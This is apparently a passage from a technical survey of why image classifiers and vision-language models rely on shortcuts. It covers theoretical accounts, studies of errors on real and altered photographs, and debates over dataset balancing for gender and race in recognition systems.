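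The classifier labeled all 1,000 training examples correctly. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the time when it did not. It relied too much on the shortcut even for data with the same proportions as the training set, where its accuracy would be about 84% and using the true feature alone would give 100%.

Puli and colleagues attribute models' preference for some features over others to the loss function. The logistic loss keeps falling as margins grow, however large they already are. Earlier work had proved that when a linear classifier can separate the classes, training approaches the *max-margin* solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

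A simplified calculation shows why a shortcut can be cheaper. Using the true feature requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1. The shortcut's values are ten times as large, so a weight of 0.1 is enough for the examples where it is right. Suppose there is one exception. Its margin is −1, so it needs another 2, which the classifier can supply by memorising the noise in that example. The 298 noise values form a pattern with a length of about 17, so the extra weights need a total length of only 2/17, or about 0.12. If the noise in other examples does not happen to resemble this pattern, the sum of squares is

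0.1² + 0.12² ≈ 0.02

The shortcut and a memorised exception thus carry a penalty about one fiftieth as large as the true feature's. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the true feature when exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, there are enough noise values relative to the number of exceptions, and the shortcut's values are large enough. This can happen even with more training examples than weights.

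The theorem also implies that more data could help. If the number of noise values stays the same, adding representative examples also adds exceptions, and memorising them all eventually becomes too demanding. The theorem would not explain why the invented learner kept to the feathers rule however many photographs it received.

To remedy this, the researchers proposed loss functions that encourage equal margins instead of ever larger ones. They proved that when there are more examples than weights, a linear classifier with exactly equal margins in this set-up uses only the true feature. On Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, their losses raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 71% to between 76% and 81%.

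Spectral decoupling is one of these losses, so its success supports both the margin account and gradient starvation and can't be used to decide between them. Puli and colleagues argue that an assumption behind the starvation theory fails in their linear example, even though spectral decoupling works there. They also reject simplicity as an explanation of that example, because the shortcut and the true feature are equally simple.

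Their example is easier than classifying photographs in that the classifier receives the true feature directly as a number, whereas a network trained on Waterbirds must first learn to extract the bird from the pixels.

### Clusters and leading eigenfunctions

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) traces some shortcuts to the number of similar images in a dataset. In Waterbirds, for example, water birds on water form a much larger group than water birds on land. The paper represents such groups as clusters of points, analyses a linear network trained to separate them, and defines features as eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel.

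The features associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, provided the cluster centres are about equally far from the origin. The network learns them faster, because with a squared-error loss the remaining error in each feature shrinks in proportion to

e^(−ηλt)

where λ is the eigenvalue, t is the training time and η is the learning rate. If one eigenvalue is four times another, then by the time the slower feature's error has halved, the faster one's has fallen to about 6%.

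Learning a feature first does not necessarily mean relying on it at the end, so the paper also calculates each feature's final weight under the same loss. If the directions from the origin to the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the size of the weight is

w = πd / (v + πd²)

where π is the cluster's share of the images, d is the distance of its centre from the origin and v is the average variance within clusters. Suppose d is 1, and compare a cluster that holds 45% of the images with one that holds 5%. With a variance of 0.5, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09, a ratio of about five to one. With a variance of 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. Large clusters therefore dominate only if images within a cluster vary enough.

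The paper criticizes the kernel analysis by Hermann and colleagues for assuming that such variation is small. In the 2026 model, that assumption removes most of the effect.

The paper also disputes how much the preference for large margins explains. As the penalty in spectral decoupling becomes very strong, the relative weights of the features approach those from squared-error training, and these weights still favour the larger clusters. Controlling margins therefore cannot always remove a shortcut. The two proofs are compatible because their assumptions differ. Puli and colleagues assume a true feature that does not vary within a class, so a classifier can give every example the same margin. In the 2026 model, the images in each cluster vary, so equal margins are generally impossible.

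Some of this influence is reasonable. The formula describes the linear function with the lowest squared error on the data. If one linear function must fit all the clusters, giving more weight to common ones is a sensible compromise, but a more flexible classifier might not need one.

The paper also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA. The labels the network tended to learn matched the leading eigenfunctions better than the correct labels did. This agrees with the theory, but the researchers found those labels by inspecting the network's own predictions. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the labels a network learns correlate with the leading eigenfunctions than that the theory can predict which shortcut a new network will learn.

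### A shortcut against a relation between two features

The kernel results describe networks whose internal features hardly change during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) removes that restriction for a two-layer ReLU network. The inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two numbers are the same or different (XOR), and neither number helps predict the label without the other. The third number is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a small share of cases.

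The network learns the shortcut first, and its response to the shortcut grows exponentially. Most examples then have large margins, which slows further learning and suppresses learning of the XOR rule. This resembles gradient starvation, but the proof does not assume that the network is almost linear. After training that would be enough to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% where it is wrong.

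Each training step uses new examples, so memorisation cannot explain the result. However, the proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the lists get longer. The excess reliance is therefore extreme on the exceptions but barely reduces average accuracy. The researchers have preliminary evidence that when the share of exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns XOR while retaining the shortcut.

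Li and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about ordinary training. They model it as an evolutionary game in which each training example is a player that can strengthen either the part of the network that detects the shortcut or the part that detects the core feature. In their model, calculating each update from the whole training set favours the shortcut, while using small random batches favours the core feature. In their experiments with coloured digits, the network learned colour before the digits. Smaller batches reduced its shortcut bias, and adding random noise to the images increased it.

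Their analysis assumes that the network has already developed separate parts for the two features, and uses a squared-error loss. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove their result for the logistic loss and very large batches, whose gradients are close to those of the whole distribution. The results therefore do not contradict each other, but neither shows how small batches affect a large image model.

### Frequency shortcuts

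Networks trained to predict continuous values tend to learn low frequencies, or coarse structure, first. If this also held for classification, it would be hard to explain why a network relies on fine texture.

Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues found in *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* that networks do not always learn low frequencies first. They made four datasets of artificial images, each with one class built from a single frequency band. A ResNet-18 learned that class first in all four datasets, even when the class contained only the highest frequencies. The order of learning depended on how clearly a band distinguished the class from the others.

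For photographs, the researchers removed one frequency at a time, measured how much the loss increased, and kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for a class. A ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes still recognised 80% of zebras from these frequencies alone. When the researchers kept the same frequencies in pictures of the other classes, the network labelled 12% of them "zebra", compared with 0.2% of unaltered pictures. It also labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes "zebra" with 99.8% confidence. This is the same kind of mistake as labelling a feather boa a bird, although none of the ten classes was correct for the person.

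A *frequency shortcut* can involve shape as well as texture. Training on stylised images discouraged the network from relying on texture, but left it able to recognise Siamese cats from a small set of frequencies that preserved aspects of their shape.

In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) developed a faster search for frequency shortcuts and applied it to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They found shortcuts in both CNNs and vision transformers, and most corresponded to textures. Compared with classes without such shortcuts, the models did better on classes with them in ordinary test photographs, but worse in cartoons, paintings and other artistic versions.

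For the class "window screen", ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the ordinary test images but 94% of images reduced to the selected frequencies. However, a fine mesh is a reasonable cue for a window screen. A class counts as having a shortcut in this search if a few frequencies are enough to identify it, which does not show that the model ignores everything else or relies on those frequencies too much. One transformer had the most frequency shortcuts but was more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrupted images.

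These studies provide experimental evidence rather than proofs. They identify which patterns easily distinguish a class, but they don't explain why a model relies on one such pattern rather than another, which still requires one of the other explanations.

### What the accounts predict

| Account | Feature that wins | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient starvation | The first to give most images a large margin | Penalising large outputs |
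| Kernel analysis | The one with the larger product of availability and separation | Making the other feature more prominent |
| Simple rules | The one that needs the least complex function | A learner that can express the other rule more simply |
| Large margins | The one that needs the smallest weights | Equal margins, or more data |
| Leading eigenfunctions | The one associated with the largest clusters | More equal clusters, or less variation within them |

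Existing experiments can distinguish between some of these predictions. Hermann and colleagues increased a network's reliance on a feature just by multiplying its values, which barely changes the complexity of the rule. Simplicity alone does not predict this increase. In the XOR problem, all the numbers have the same size, and the network learns the simpler rule first. Both size and simplicity therefore seem to matter.

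The accounts appear to conflict most over linear networks, in which Hermann and colleagues found little bias and Puli and colleagues found a strong bias. The difference probably comes from the data. Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained only the two features, so a linear network had no noise it could use to memorise exceptions. Puli and colleagues' set-up is more realistic in this respect, because real photographs contain plenty of irrelevant detail.

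The margin and XOR results are the clearest proofs that excess reliance can arise from representative data, because in both cases the network does not learn an available perfect rule. The kernel analysis also applies to representative data, but it compares the influence of two features without calculating how much of it is excessive.

None of the proofs explains why networks prefer parts in particular. The XOR result comes closest. It shows that a single informative number can suppress the learning of a relation between two others, much as feathers might suppress the learning of how a bird's body is arranged. But the networks in these proofs are fully connected, so their architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours, and rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way would not change the results. To explain why a network favours a small region over the arrangement of a whole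 object, a theory would have to include how the architecture treats distance, such as through the small filters of a CNN.

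## Evidence from errors on ordinary photographs and in current systems

Most of the experiments so far used images that researchers had cut up, repainted, blurred or drawn from scratch. A network might fail on an image of a cat with elephant skin and still make few mistakes of that kind on the photographs people give it. Unaltered photographs are a better guide to real mistakes, but a good network gets most of them right. Researchers therefore have to search for its errors, and how they search limits what they can learn from them.

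### Photographs chosen because a network got them wrong

The best-known collection of such errors is ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes, mainly from the nature website iNaturalist, Flickr and a search engine, and tested two ResNet-50s on them. They deleted a photograph if the networks labelled any of ten crops correctly, or if either network gave the right class a probability above 15%. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion between two classes at most 15 times. They then selected clear photographs by hand. For dragonflies, they started with 81,413 pictures, had 8,925 left after the networks' filter and 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and kept 80.

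The researchers estimate that people label about 90% of the final set correctly. DenseNet-121, a CNN that wasn't used to select the images, got about 2% right, although ordinary classifiers score at least 90% on the usual ImageNet photographs of the same classes. CNNs therefore share many of these errors. But ImageNet-A is a hand-picked set of failures, so percentages calculated on it don't describe the errors a network makes in ordinary use. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, ImageNet-A is about 50 from ImageNet's validation and test sets, which are about 1 from each other.

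Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and described recurring mistakes. Some look like part-for-whole shortcuts. Networks labelled thin radiating lines "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders, and labelled bicycles and even plain circles "tricycle". Others look like context shortcuts, such as "shovel" for snow, "nail" for wood and, again, "hummingbird" for a feeder. Networks made these mistakes on real photographs, so part-for-whole errors do occur outside the laboratory. The researchers did not count the errors of each type, and most of the cues are a person's guesses from looking at the pictures.

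### Matching textures to classes

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, tried to replace such guesses with a measurement. They started with 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 textures, such as grids, stripes and fur-like surfaces, and recorded which object ResNet-50 named for each. From these answers they calculated how strongly the network links texture i with class j:

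association = P(j | i) × P(i | j) × (1 − Hᵢ) × (1 − Hⱼ)

P(j | i) is the share of pictures of texture i that the network puts in class j, and P(i | j) is the share of the texture pictures in class j that show texture i. The entropies Hᵢ and Hⱼ measure how widely the texture's pictures are spread over classes and how widely the class's pictures are spread over textures. The score is high when the network puts most pictures of a texture in one class and puts few other textures there. Many of the strongest links make sense, such as grids with window screens and waffle patterns with waffle irons. The link between paisley and aprons is less reasonable, since an apron can have any pattern.

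The network labelled more than 25,000 of the textures, about 7% of the set, with over 96% confidence, although they showed no objects. Texture alone can therefore be enough to produce a high-confidence label.

Hoak and colleagues identified the texture in an ordinary photograph by comparing the network's probabilities for it with the network's associations for each of the 56 textures and choosing the closest match. They then found the most common texture for each class in ImageNet's validation photographs. In over 90% of ImageNet-A photographs, the texture differed from the usual texture of the true class. In up to 60%, depending on the network, it also matched the usual texture of the class the network wrongly chose. They conclude that texture bias explains these errors.

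The method is partly circular because it identifies the texture from the network's own output. If a network labels a photograph of a dragonfly "honeycomb", its probabilities are concentrated on "honeycomb", so the method will tend to pick a texture that the network associates with honeycombs, whatever the photograph looks like. For most correctly labelled dragonflies, it will pick a texture associated with dragonflies. A mismatch is therefore likely whenever the network makes a confident mistake, even if the background or the insect's outline caused the mistake. The same problem affects their finding that networks were up to 67 percentage points more accurate on validation photographs with the usual texture of their class.

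Chance is also a poor baseline here, because a texture picked at random from 56 would differ from the usual one about 98% of the time. Random selection alone could therefore produce a mismatch rate above 90%.

However, ten graduate students agreed with the method's choice of texture 61% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Each student looked at 200 validation photographs and chose the best of four textures, one of which was the method's choice. Agreement was over 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". For coiled snakes, the students tended to choose "swirly", while the method chose "flecked", which fits the scales. The network is usually right on these ordinary photographs, so this check does not establish that the method works on the errors in ImageNet-A. A stronger test would have people name the textures in ImageNet-A without any information from the network.

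### Confidence from a few pixels

Another way to find the cue behind an answer is to remove as much of the photograph as possible without changing the answer. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest set of pixels S for which

f(x_S) ≥ τ

where x_S is the image with every other pixel blanked out, f is the network's confidence in its original answer, and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. Their program blanks the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least, then repeats this with the pixels that remain. For the larger ImageNet photographs, it uses gradients to choose many pixels at a time.

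On CIFAR-10, the researchers kept the last 5% of pixels remaining in each image, about 50 pixels. They tested ordinary networks on these pixels, then trained new networks on them alone. For comparison, they did the same with 5% of pixels chosen at random.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, whole images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Ordinary network, selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
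| Ordinary network, random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| New network trained on selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| New network trained on random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

On average, the ordinary networks were slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the whole images. Four people who classified 100 of these sparse images got 19% right, where guessing would give 10%. Carter and colleagues use the term *overinterpretation* when a network finds strong evidence for a class in a region where a person sees nothing meaningful.

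A test set drawn from the same source as the training images can't reveal the problem, because the same patterns appear in it and lead to the right answer just as often. The developer in the feathers example had the same difficulty.

The researchers also take the success of the new networks as proof that the sparse patterns are real regularities in CIFAR-10. The selection process weakens that argument, because the program chose the pixels using a trained network that had already processed the whole image. The choice of pixels can therefore carry information about that network's answer, and a new network could learn to use it even if the colours of 50 pixels would not normally be enough to identify the object. The last row of the table avoids this problem. The new networks there were right about half the time, five times as often as guessing would be, so a small, scattered sample of pixels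 does carry a surprising amount of information about the class.

The selected pixels are also specific to one network. Pixels chosen with one ResNet-18 gave that network 94.8% accuracy, but gave only 25.8% to a second ResNet-18 trained the same way from different starting weights. In this respect, the pixels resemble the metamers that only one network recognised.

On ImageNet, the CNN Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence, and these pixels were often near the edges of the photograph. They were mostly on the plate and table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and were in the sky for traffic lights and street signs. These cues come from the surroundings, so the examples are better evidence of context shortcuts than of part-for-whole shortcuts.

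As with frequency shortcuts, a cue that is enough for an answer is not necessarily the one the network used. The network might recognise the pizza without the plate. Networks needed fewer pixels for their wrong answers than for their right ones, which is some evidence that sparse cues contribute to errors. This was true even though they were less confident when they were wrong, which would normally mean that they needed more pixels to reach the threshold.

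It is less clear whether this reliance is excessive. The researchers trained and tested networks with a random fifth of the pixels blanked out, which made them depend on larger sets of pixels. Accuracy rose by 5–6 percentage points on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images but fell by 1–3 points on ordinary ones. The small patterns therefore seem to help on images like those in the training set, though some of the drop in accuracy may come from testing with missing pixels.

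### Rulers in photographs of skin

Carter and colleagues illustrate the danger with a skin cancer classifier described in a 2017 news article. The classifier did well on its test images, but it turned out to be using the rulers in some of them. Dermatologists put a ruler in the picture when they already suspect cancer, so rulers predicted cancer in the test images as well as in the training images.

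The ruler is a context cue, separate from the growth on the skin. It comes from the examination, unlike a surgical scar or a bandage, which comes from treatment and would appear in the picture only after doctors had acted on a diagnosis.

The case also shows how a predictive cue can be useless. If the classifier is used only on photographs from the same clinics, the ruler will keep predicting cancer, and even the best possible classifier would use it. But the ruler only reflects what the doctor already suspected. A second failure, dataset bias, occurs if patients start photographing their own skin without a ruler, because the classifier then loses the cue and may miss cancers.

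### Familiar objects with extra or missing parts

Many current systems do more than label a picture. A *vision-language model* answers questions about it by combining an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, with a language model. Researchers test these models by asking ordinary questions that a user might ask about altered pictures of familiar objects, such as a cat with three legs.

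In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. All five answered every question about a set of normal pictures correctly. On altered pictures, which included logos with an extra stripe and chessboards with a missing piece, their average accuracy was 17%. They gave the usual answer, such as four legs for a dog that had five, 76% of the time. For animals with an extra leg, average accuracy was 2%. Yet a simple classifier trained on the output of image encoders from such models could identify the number of legs 95% of the time, so the encoders' output contained this information and the failure came at a later stage.

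Those scores are already out of date. In October 2026, a website that compiles benchmark results listed a model called Seed 2.1 Pro at 83.6% on what appears to be the same test (AnotherWrapper, 2026).

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built a larger test with 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair shows the same subject with a normal and an abnormal number of some part, such as a car with four wheels and one with six. They asked 16 models to choose the number of parts from four options. Average accuracy was 91.6% on normal pictures and 49.5% on altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, although those figures come from majority votes among 25 screened participants, which hide individual mistakes.

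On altered pictures, 77% of the models' wrong answers gave the normal number. Models were much more likely to overlook a missing part than an added one. They gave the normal number for 64–67% of the pictures with parts removed, compared with 22–36% of those with parts added. Assuming that an unseen part is still there is reasonable for ordinary photographs, where a leg that cannot be seen is usually hidden behind something. But the researchers had checked that the relevant region was in full view in these pictures.

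*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed an essential part of an object and tested whether models reported it missing. Four of the ten models did so less than half the time. Even when given the correct result from a simulated detector, most models reported the absence less than 75% of the time.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, tested models on images with missing parts, abnormal numbers and other changes, such as altered fashion logos and brain scans in which the tumour region came from a different type of scan. Their questions reminded the model of what is usually true, which makes the test harder. They also gave models a cropped or enlarged view of the altered region. This helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but had little effect on several open models or lowered their scores.

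| Test | Model | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | Average of five models | 100% | 17.1% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| *MissingBench-Verified* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 44.1% |

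The tests use different pictures and questions, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse on altered pictures than two smaller open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8 27B (62.1%). Alzahrani and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning for their main results. Turning it on for four of the open-weight models raised average accuracy by only 3.8 percentage points, but they did not try this with Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Luna, the other commercial model in the test.

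These errors are the reverse of the feathers rule, in which a model infers the whole from a part and calls a feather boa a bird. A model that counts four legs on a three-legged cat has recognised the whole and infers the parts from what it has learned about cats. The tests are therefore good evidence of perceptual bias, since people expect a system to count what is in the picture, but they do not show how the model recognised the cat, which may have been by its fur, its face or its whole body.

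Alzahrani and colleagues tested what causes these errors. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question had almost no effect, so the models did not need the animal's name to recall the usual number of parts. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the subject causes some of the errors. Warning the models that pictures might be altered also raised accuracy by 4.3 points. Each change closed less than a tenth of the 48-point gap between models and people, so most of the gap remains unexplained.

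Vo and colleagues got a larger effect by removing the background, which raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Context therefore seems to encourage the usual answer. But for some subjects, such as flags, removing the background also changed the picture considerably, which may simply have made the subject harder to recognise.

### Colour, texture and shape in vision-language models

Knowledge of what is normal does not always override the picture. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) showed models familiar objects in the wrong colour, and they named the colour shown in 64–79% of clean images. The models may have done better here than with missing legs because colour covers much of an object, whereas a missing leg affects a small region. Testing both changes on the same objects would help to settle this. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.5,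 on unusual pictures, using neutral questions that don't hint that anything is wrong.

The language model can also affect whether a vision-language model relies more on texture or shape. According to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), vision-language models do not simply inherit this preference from their image encoders, and rewording the question can shift it in some models.

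Language can also affect image models during training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) compared ordinary image encoders with encoders trained with the help of language. On small images whose shape and texture belonged to different classes, the ordinary encoders mostly followed texture, while the language-guided ones shifted towards shape. As with other cue-conflict tests, this shift could come from weaker use of texture rather than better recognition of shape.

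### When a part is meant to suggest something else

Some pictures are meant to bring to mind something they don't show. A photograph of a canvas and a paintbrush can suggest an artist, and car keys can suggest a car. In *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy*, Ghosh, Liu and Jiang (2026) tested whether vision-language models understand such pictures.

A language model listed objects associated with a concept and described a scene containing some of them without naming the concept. An image generator drew the scene, and people checked the results. The final test has 2,000 pictures of 1,000 concepts, each with four possible answers. In one picture, an elderly man, an hourglass and a child in the sand suggest "age", and the wrong options are "recuperation", "contentment" and "disability".

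People chose the intended concept 86.9% of the time. The best model, InternVL3 78B, scored 65.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.2%. All nine models scored between 61% and 66%, so size made little difference. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so later ones may do better.

Interpreting metonymy is a different ability from resisting a part-for-whole shortcut. A model that labels anything with feathers "bird" makes errors because it treats a part as proof that the whole is present. In the metonymy test, the artist is absent, but the model must still connect the brush to the artist to answer correctly. A model could do this well and still label a feather boa "bird", or do badly at both, so a low score on the metonymy test does not show that a model relies too much on parts.

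Ghosh and colleagues also sorted 250 answers by the kind of association involved. Models did best with established symbols, such as a dove for peace (76.3%, compared with 92.1% for people), and worst with objects that only tend to occur alongside the concept (54.5%, compared with 75.2% for people). Some of the difficulty comes from pictures that may be ambiguous. A projector and a whiteboard, for instance, could suggest teaching or a business presentation. The researchers also chose the wrong options partly by using CLIP to find concepts with similar-looking pictures. Models whose image encoders resemble CLIP may therefore have more trouble than people telling those concepts apart.

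## Evidence from changing the data or the learner separately

If an error comes from the training images, changing them should remove it, even with the same learner. If it comes from the learner, a different learner trained on the same images should avoid it. Many of the comparisons described so far, such as those between DINOv2 and ordinary vision transformers, changed both the images and the learner.

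The feathers example shows why changing one thing at a time may not be enough. Suppose one learner always adopts the feathers rule, while another always finds the best possible classifier for feathers and bodies. Each trains once on photographs from nature magazines, which lack the 45 boas, dusters and headdresses, and once on the representative set. On the 10,000 representative photographs, they make these numbers of errors:

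| Training photographs | Learner that adopts the feathers rule | Learner that finds the best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| From magazines | 65 | 50 |
| Representative | 65 | 15 |

Correcting only the photographs brings no improvement with the first learner, so a developer may conclude that nothing was wrong with the original photographs. Replacing only the learner, while keeping the magazine photographs, removes 15 errors, and the developer may conclude that the learner was a minor problem. Replacing both removes 50 errors. The effect of the data depends on the learner, which a developer can see only by comparing all four results.

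A fix that works does not necessarily reveal the cause either. If the developer added feathers to nearly all the photographs without birds, the first learner would stop relying on feathers, even though the original photographs were representative and the error came from the learner. Correcting an error by changing the data is evidence of dataset bias only if the change makes the training images more like the images the model is used on.

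### The argument over data

In June 2020, AI researchers argued on Twitter about whether biased data explain biased systems. The argument began with PULSE, a program that turns a pixelated face into a sharp one. According to The Gradient, a user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man's face. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, blamed training photographs that showed mainly white people. He said that the same system, trained on a dataset from Senegal, would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, replied that the harms could not be reduced to dataset bias.

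LeCun then clarified that he considered data the main source of bias in modern systems, but not the only one. Engineers used to design a model's features by hand, which introduced their own assumptions, whereas modern networks learn features from raw pixels. He listed architecture and the training objective among possible causes, but doubted that choosing one standard type of network over another would make a system favour particular groups of people. Critics answered that what a model learns always depends on how data, architecture, loss function and training algorithm interact.

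One critic, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, suggested that the loss function alone could change the faces. He wrote that with training data from the whole American population, a loss based on average error would make almost everyone look white, while one based on median error might make more people look black. A small calculation supports his claim that the loss function matters, but not the direction he predicted. Suppose several faces fit the same blurred picture, and a certain pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in 80% of them and 0.3 in the rest. Average squared error is lowest at the mean, 0.7, and average absolute error is lowest at the median, 0.8. In this example, switching from squared to absolute error moves the pixel further from the minority's value.

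PULSE's developers also blamed unbalanced data, according to The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room*. After they trained the system on more varied faces, its accuracy with respect to race still ranged from 79% to 90%.

Hooker (2021), in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, argues that models can amplify the bias in their dataset, not merely reflect it, and that some designs are better than others. Hooker also points out that to correct a dataset by resampling or reweighting it, developers must know in advance which sensitive features cause the problem and have labels for those features and for everything that can stand in for them. Changing the design may be less work than collecting such comprehensive data. According to FinRegLab's summary of the essay, two design choices can affect accuracy for groups with little training data: how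 long to train, and whether to use differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person in the training set.

The two sides were partly discussing different questions, since LeCun was explaining why one system failed and Hooker was asking what developers can change. "Bias" in this debate also means worse results for some groups of people, which can happen without excess reliance. If the photographs of one group contain less useful detail, even the best possible classifier will make more mistakes on that group.

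### Balancing women and men

Developers often respond to bias by balancing a dataset so that each group appears equally often with each label. A balanced dataset may not be representative. If most people cooking in real photographs are women, a dataset with equal numbers of women and men cooking doesn't match those photographs.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested whether balancing prevents a model from exaggerating links with gender. They trained ResNet-50 to name objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, or actions in another collection, imSitu, using only pictures of people. The models did not have to predict gender. The researchers then trained a second network, called an attacker, to guess from the model's output whether the picture showed a man or a woman. They trained another attacker on the correct labels, after adding random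 mistakes until these labels were only as accurate as the model. Their measure compares the two:

amplification = attacker's accuracy using the model's output − attacker's accuracy using the altered labels

To balance the data, the researchers removed photographs until each object or action appeared about equally often with women and men. In a separate experiment, they changed the learner by training the network together with a critic that predicted gender from the network's internal features. The network's loss function favored naming objects correctly while making the critic's predictions less accurate. The table shows amplification in percentage points.

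| Training photographs | Ordinary training | Training with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 9.9 | 4.6 |
| COCO, balanced | 10.4 | 2.5 |
| imSitu, original | 20.5 | 6.6 |
| imSitu, balanced | 21.6 | 4.6 |

Balancing the data did not reduce amplification under ordinary training, but the critic reduced it by more than half. On the original photographs, the critic lowered the models' F1 scores by only 1.2 points for COCO and 2.3 for imSitu, so most of the information about gender contributed little to the task.

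Wang and colleagues suggest that the data, rather than the learner, may cause the amplification. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of women and men cooking, and children often appear in those pictures but are not labelled. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women in the dataset as a whole, the model will then predict cooking too often for women. Developers cannot balance features that nobody has labelled, which is the second of Hooker's conditions.

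Some evidence supports this explanation. When the researchers covered the people in COCO with black rectangles, amplification fell from 9.9 to 5.3 points. The surroundings probably supplied some of the remaining information, though the shape of the rectangle may also have helped the attacker.

The measure may overstate amplification, because one attacker received the model's graded scores for every object and the other received only yes-or-no labels. Graded scores can contain information about a person's appearance that never affects the model's final answers. Balancing also reduced COCO from 22,826 training photographs to 6,156, so the comparison changed the size of the dataset as well as its balance.

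### Balancing faces

Face recognition systems decide whether two photographs show the same person, whereas *Gender Shades* examined systems that classify faces by gender. Face recognition systems can make a false match, treating photographs of two people as the same person, or a false non-match, treating two photographs of one person as different people. They are usually less accurate for women.

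In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained 42 ResNet-50 networks, using two photo collections, three loss functions and seven selections of women and men. They allowed only one false match in every 100,000 pairs of different people, then counted how many pairs of the same person each network accepted. Networks trained on equal numbers of women and men did better on men in 22 of 24 comparisons. In one of the other two, the network failed almost completely on both sexes.

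The table shows the results for the most accurate combination of photographs and loss function, tested on mugshots of white people. The number of people and photographs in training stayed the same.

| Share of women in training | Genuine pairs accepted, men | Genuine pairs accepted, women |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.9% | 97.7% |
| 75% | 98.6% | 97.6% |
| 50% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| 25% | 99.2% | 96.5% |
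| 0% | 99.5% | 94.9% |

Leaving women out of the training data harms accuracy for women, so the data matter. But training on equal numbers of women and men did not produce equal accuracy. With this combination, the accuracy gap was smallest on all four sets of test photographs when women made up 75% of the training data.

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, found something similar for race. They trained networks on 89 mixtures of the four categories in their dataset: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Each mixture had 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. They measured bias by the variance of accuracy across the four groups. The balanced mixture had a variance of 13.5. A mixture with 30% African faces and equal shares of the other three groups had a variance of 8.2 and the same average accuracy,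 74.8%. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 73.0% on African faces and fell from 80.7% to 79.3% on Caucasian ones.

Chance may have influenced the exact figures. With 28.3% African faces, the variance was 12.2, although the two mixtures differed in only about 80 of the 5,000 places. The broader finding, that a balanced mixture does not give the most even results, appeared with two different training methods.

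Equal numbers of photographs from different groups may also differ in usefulness. In a separate experiment, a network trained only on Asian faces correctly judged 71.8% of Asian test pairs, while networks trained only on African or only on Caucasian faces correctly judged 75.0% and 76.4% of the same pairs. Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame in the training photographs than in the test photographs, and Gwilliam and colleagues think this may have contributed to the result. Counting people would not reveal this kind of dataset bias.

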